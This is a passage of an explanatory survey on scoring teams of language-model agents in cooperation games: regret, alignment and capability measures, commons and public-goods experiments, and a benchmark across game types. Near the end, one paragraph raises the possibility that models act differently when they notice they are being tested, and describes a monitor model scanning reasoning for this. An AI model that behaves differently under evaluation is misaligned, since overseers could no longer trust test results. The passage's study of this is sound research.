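In the games so far, a table listed every payoff, but teams of language-model agents usually have no such table. Even researchers who design the environment must work out the best joint outcome before they can score what the agents do.

### What the measures require

| Measure | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Normalised regret | Attained welfare, and the highest and lowest welfare of any outcome |
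| Alignment loss | Attainable welfare and each player's best payoff |
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's and its principal's payoffs over a representative set of outcomes |
| Collective alignment (CA) | All players' payoffs over such a set |
| Individual capability (IC) | What each of an agent's options would give it, with the others' choices fixed |
| Collective capability (CC) | Attained and attainable welfare, and the welfare of the worst exact and approximate equilibria |

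The first obstacle is often that the payoffs are unknown. Mumcu and Yilmaz, who had agents weigh their own reward against the group's, note that an agent's reward often can't be observed directly, so heuristics or another model have to approximate it.

The optimum can also be unknown. Ten agents with eleven options each have 11¹⁰ possible outcomes, or about 26 billion. A formula for the payoffs can make finding it easy, but most shared code bases and office workflows have no such formula.

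Equilibria are harder still to calculate, and they may predict the agents' behaviour poorly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies a game of allocating network resources and a Cournot game, in which competing firms choose how much to produce. The agents tended to cooperate rather than converge to the Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the context was not zero-sum. Attained welfare therefore has to be measured from the agents' observed behaviour, although CC requires the worst equilibrium as a baseline.

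### Estimating the measures from samples

Sourbut and colleagues ask what we can infer from a random sample of outcomes if we know every agent's and principal's payoffs at each sampled outcome. They estimate IA and CA by applying the usual formulas to those outcomes alone.

Capabilities are harder to estimate because they depend on what the agents could have done instead, and capable agents may never produce the worse outcomes we need for comparison. The estimates, given in the paper's Proposition 8, rest on three assumptions. All payoffs are non-negative, we observe the agents both alone and together, and with enough data the sample includes every outcome that agents with their capabilities could produce. Then:

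- CC is at most the ratio used earlier for the route game, which is the lowest total payoff the agents produce together divided by the highest.
- IC is at most the agent's payoff divided by the best payoff that any of its observed strategies would have given it against the same choices by the others. We calculate this ratio for every outcome the agent produces when acting alone, and take the smallest.

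The limit on CC follows from its definition. As before, w* is attainable welfare, w₀ is the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest welfare that individual errors allow.

1. Agents acting together reach totals between w_ε + CC·(w* − w₀) and w_ε + (w* − w₀).
2. If w_ε were 0, the lowest of these totals divided by the highest would be exactly CC.
3. Since w_ε cannot be negative, it adds the same non-negative amount to both totals. This can only move the ratio closer to 1, so the ratio is at least CC.

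In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with an IC of 1 and a CC of 0 reach totals between 2 and 4, so the estimate is still 0.5.

Outcomes missing from the sample can only raise the ratio, so it is still an upper limit when the sample is small. But agents that fail in the same way every time will get a perfect estimate. Two agents that always defect have a CC of 0, but their estimate is 1 because their lowest and highest totals are both 2. An agent that always cooperates has an IC of 0, but its estimate is also 1 because the sample contains no other strategy to compare with cooperation.

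In simulations of 100 random delegation games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment easier to infer than capabilities. The simulations do not show whether stronger assumptions or a different set-up would improve the estimates of capabilities. With language models, capabilities may be easier to infer than alignment, because researchers can make agents play alone or together as often as they like but cannot read an agent's utilities from its output.

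### Alone, together and under a planner

An experimenter who controls the environment can do better than sampling. If the optimum can be calculated, three runs with the same model help to separate the causes of a loss:

- Alone: one agent plays against scripted partners whose choices it knows, with instructions to earn as much as it can. Its shortfall from the best response shows whether it understands its own options.
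- Together: the agents play one another, and the result gives their coordination loss.
- Planner: a single copy of the model chooses every agent's action, with instructions to maximise the total. Its shortfall from the optimum measures planning errors, since it has nobody to disagree or coordinate with.

A commons game from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) is simple enough to work through. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 10. The units left in the pool are tripled and divided equally. If X is the total taken, player i's payoff is

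uᵢ = xᵢ + 3·(100 − X)/10.

Taking one more unit gains a player 1 and costs it 0.3 as its share of the pool, so taking 10 is always best for the individual. The group gains 1 and loses 3, so welfare is 300 − 2X. The three levels of welfare are:

- In equilibrium, everyone takes 10 and nothing remains. Attained welfare is 100.
- If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30. Attainable welfare is 300.
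- A player does best by taking 10 while the others take nothing, which gives it 10 + 27 = 37. Ideal welfare is 370.

Coordination loss in equilibrium is therefore 200, and alignment loss is 70. Mutual restraint becomes stable once each player gives the group a social weight of 0.26.

Suppose ten language-model agents take 60 units in total when they play together, while a planner running on the same model takes 5.

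| Who chooses | Total taken | Welfare | Coordination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 5 | 290 | 10 |
| Ten separate agents | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| Ten perfectly selfish players | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The planner's result suggests that planning errors account for about 10 of the agents' loss of 120. The solo run explains why the agents still do better than selfish players. If each agent takes 10 when told to maximise its own points, it knows how to exploit the pool, so its restraint in the group is not a mistake. If it takes only 6, as it does in the group, it may have misunderstood the payoffs.

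The remaining 110 could come from conflicting interests or failed coordination. A fourth run can help distinguish the two by keeping the agents separate but instructing each to maximise the total. If they follow the instruction, their interests coincide. In this commons they would then have nothing to coordinate, because every unit taken lowers welfare by 2 whatever the others do. In the mammoth hunt they could still fail to coordinate, if they expected each other to gather.

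### A shared reserve with a computed planner

The best-known early experiment on language models in a commons is GovSim (2024), in which most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource, though a group's failure alone does not show that a better result was possible. Researchers have since repeated the experiment in other languages and studied the effects of punishment and unequal power. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) examines how such groups develop norms.

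*Draining the Energy Commons* addresses this by calculating what a planner would do and what selfish users would do. Four copies of one model each run a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. They can store energy, contribute to a shared reserve, draw from it or cut their consumption. Each has instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as possible. The agents know that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but they cannot communicate or see one another's past choices.

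The reserve holds 60 kilowatt-hours and replenishes fastest when half full. The households together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it, and the experiment varies the most it can replenish in a round, from 13.75 kilowatt-hours down to 9.17. The score is the reserve gap, the average share by which the reserve falls short of half full. The table gives the mean over ten runs of 24 rounds.

| Demand ÷ highest replenishment | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
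|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated selfish users, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated selfish users, less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The patient selfish users value each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's, and the less patient ones at 90%. The patient users preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone does not explain why the language models drained it. The models' results resemble those of the less patient users.

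This could still result from poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve recovers, or failed coordination, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between them. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap at the highest scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that planning errors had caused much of it. The gaps of GPT and Grok did not change significantly. Having one copy of each model run all four households would be a more direct test of planning.

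The calculations cover only users who contribute, save and draw fixed fractions, and the equilibrium for selfish users is approximate. They also assume the game never ends, while the models played 24 rounds without knowing when it would end.

The reserve gap measures a physical quantity rather than welfare regret, and the two may rank groups differently. At the highest scarcity, the Grok households had the largest gap, but the Gemini households had to buy more electricity from the grid (39.7 kilowatt-hours per run, compared with 28.4 for Grok). The welfare function in the calculations counts each kilowatt-hour from the grid as a loss of 1 and each kilowatt-hour of reduced consumption as a loss of 1/2. In this function, the reserve has value only through the electricity it later supplies.

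### From groups of 4 to groups of 256

Willis and colleagues score welfare by "welfare efficiency", which is 0 for the lowest total payoff possible in a game and 1 for the highest. It therefore equals 1 minus the ratio of regret to the welfare range. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three 20-round games and turn these strategies into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that favours the group. With 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, they could simulate groups of up to 256 players.

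They then simulated 512 users who tend to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earns more. The table shows the welfare efficiency these populations eventually reached.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The public goods game is the one described earlier. Contributions are doubled, so a contributor in a group of 64 gets back only 1/32 of what it gives. Individual and group interests therefore conflict, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A score of 4% is close to what a group would get if nobody contributed. Small groups do better partly because some consist entirely of group-minded strategies, which earn a lot there and so are more likely to be copied.

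The low score in the collective risk game, by contrast, comes partly from failed coordination. Everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1. Welfare is highest when exactly half contribute. This is an equilibrium, because a contributor who withdrew would gain 1 but lose 2. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one player's contribution would not be enough to reach the threshold. A group of 64 in which nobody contributed would score 24%, almost the same as the simulated populations, which ended up near this equilibrium even though a better one was available. Conflict also plays a part, because the players have different preferences about who should contribute.

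Groups with no selfish strategies also lost welfare. In the collective risk game, they tended to contribute too much. If all 64 players contributed, the group would score only 75%, because half of the contributions would be wasted. In the shared-resource game, a group of 64 of Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about 50% efficiency, although these strategies did well in groups of four. Since all of these strategies had instructions to favour the group, conflicting interests are an unlikely cause. The strategies may have been badly designed, or they may not have worked together in a large group.

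### A benchmark that varies the type of game

Comparing results across games can also help identify the cause of a failure. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each built on one of six two-player games. In one scenario, the model plays a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development while a rival faces the same choice.

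The score is the share of cases in which the models choose what maximises the total payoff. Unlike regret, this success rate does not distinguish a slightly worse outcome from a disastrous one. Across all models and games, the average was 61%.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
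| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Coordination | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% |
| No conflict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All scenarios | 61% | 87% | 63% | 63% |

The stag hunt is the mammoth hunt without shared food. Both players like the joint hunt best, but hunting the stag alone is risky. In chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The battle of the sexes resembles the choice between the Bach and Stravinsky concerts.

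GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score for nearly opposite reasons. Gemini rarely cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, where its payoff favours defection, but usually does in the stag hunt, where the players' interests align. A self-interested player that trusts its partner would act this way. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, so conflicting interests cannot explain most of its failures. In the stag hunt, it seems to favour the safe option.

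The games without conflict test the models' competence. The models almost never failed them, so they can recognise a good outcome when there is no conflict. But there are only 28 such scenarios, and they require little strategic reasoning.

Cobben and colleagues also repeated their analysis with two other welfare functions, the worst-off player's payoff and the product of gains. The same outcomes were best under all three functions in 90% of scenarios, and all the exceptions were games of chicken, so the choice of function doesn't affect the score for most of this benchmark. Changing the rules matters more. It improved results by up to 31%, and mediation was the most effective change.

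### Does more reasoning help the group?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with related models that do not. Its public goods game also doubles contributions but has only four players, who each have 100 points to keep or contribute. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 one-round games.

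| Model without extended reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps had a similar effect. With 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of games.

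A player who contributes loses 50 points after receiving a share of the return, and the other three gain 50 each. The group earns 800 points in a round if everyone contributes and 400 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 250, so ideal welfare is 1,000 (4 × 250). In equilibrium, coordination loss is 400 and alignment loss is 200.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned an average of 740. These figures are consistent with the cooperation rates if they measure gains over a group that never contributes, in which case the maximum is 4,000. On that reading, regret was about 2% of the welfare range for GPT-4o and 82% for o1.

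Conflicting interests are a plausible cause for o1, because contributing always lowers a player's payoff for that round. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less. Over many rounds, even selfish players can gain by cooperating as long as others do, yet the o1 groups did not establish such cooperation.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the same contrast in public goods games where players can join an institution that punishes free-riders. Models without extended reasoning contributed more, joined the institution more often and earned higher total payoffs.

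A simpler model may cooperate without understanding the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperation is best for both the individual and the group. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all with reasoning, cooperated every time, but models without reasoning did not always cooperate. The test had only one run per model and condition. In the main game, the reasoning models responded strongly to their partner's strategy, so they were not simply selfish.

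These results are compatible if reasoning mainly brings an agent closer to its own best response. In a one-round public goods game, the best response is to contribute nothing. In the energy commons, a selfish user with enough patience preserves the reserve, and Gemini preserved it much better with more reasoning. A higher IC helps the group only if the game rewards individuals for doing what is good for everyone. Claude 4.5 Opus, which chose the best option for the group in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, seems to have based its choices in the scenarios on more than its own payoff.

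### What the scores depend on

Scoring agents by points assumes that they are trying to earn points. Li and Shirado's prompt gives the points for each choice but no goal. One possible explanation they suggest for GPT-4o's contributions is that its training favoured cooperative answers. If so, its choices reflect preferences that the payoff table leaves out. In the energy commons, the agents were given a goal in words but never saw the formula used in the benchmark calculations.

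If points represent a model's preferences, rescaling them all equally should not change how it plays. Yet o1 cooperated somewhat more when its endowment was larger.

Wording also matters. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* warns that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. Cobben and colleagues measured how much the order of options and game-theoretic language affect their results. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the group-minded one. Strategies written under different synonyms usually resembled others with the same attitude, but those written under "collective" in the shared-resource game did not.

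Models may also act differently if they notice they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model look through the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had noticed, and it found such signs in only 0.34% of cases. This method can detect only what a model writes down.

The mix of partners also changes the results. When two GPT-4o players played with two o1 players, the initial cooperation rate was 57.5%, halfway between the two models' usual rates. It later fell below 50%, as GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became only slightly more cooperative. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies dropped sharply when around 40% of the strategies were group-minded. We therefore cannot predict the score of a mixed group by averaging the scores of uniform ones. The energy experiment covers only groups of identical models.

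*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* claims in its title that small games predict how agents behave in deployment, at least for scientific work. Willis and colleagues are more cautious about their own games, in which players choose between two actions, cannot communicate and never revise their strategies. They read their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions.

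In many deployments, nobody knows the optimum. To calculate the coordination loss in Anthropic's experiment with job queues, for example, we would need to know how many jobs the best possible schedule could have completed and how much each job was worth to its user. Researchers can instead use the best result that any group has achieved, but this gives only a lower bound on regret.
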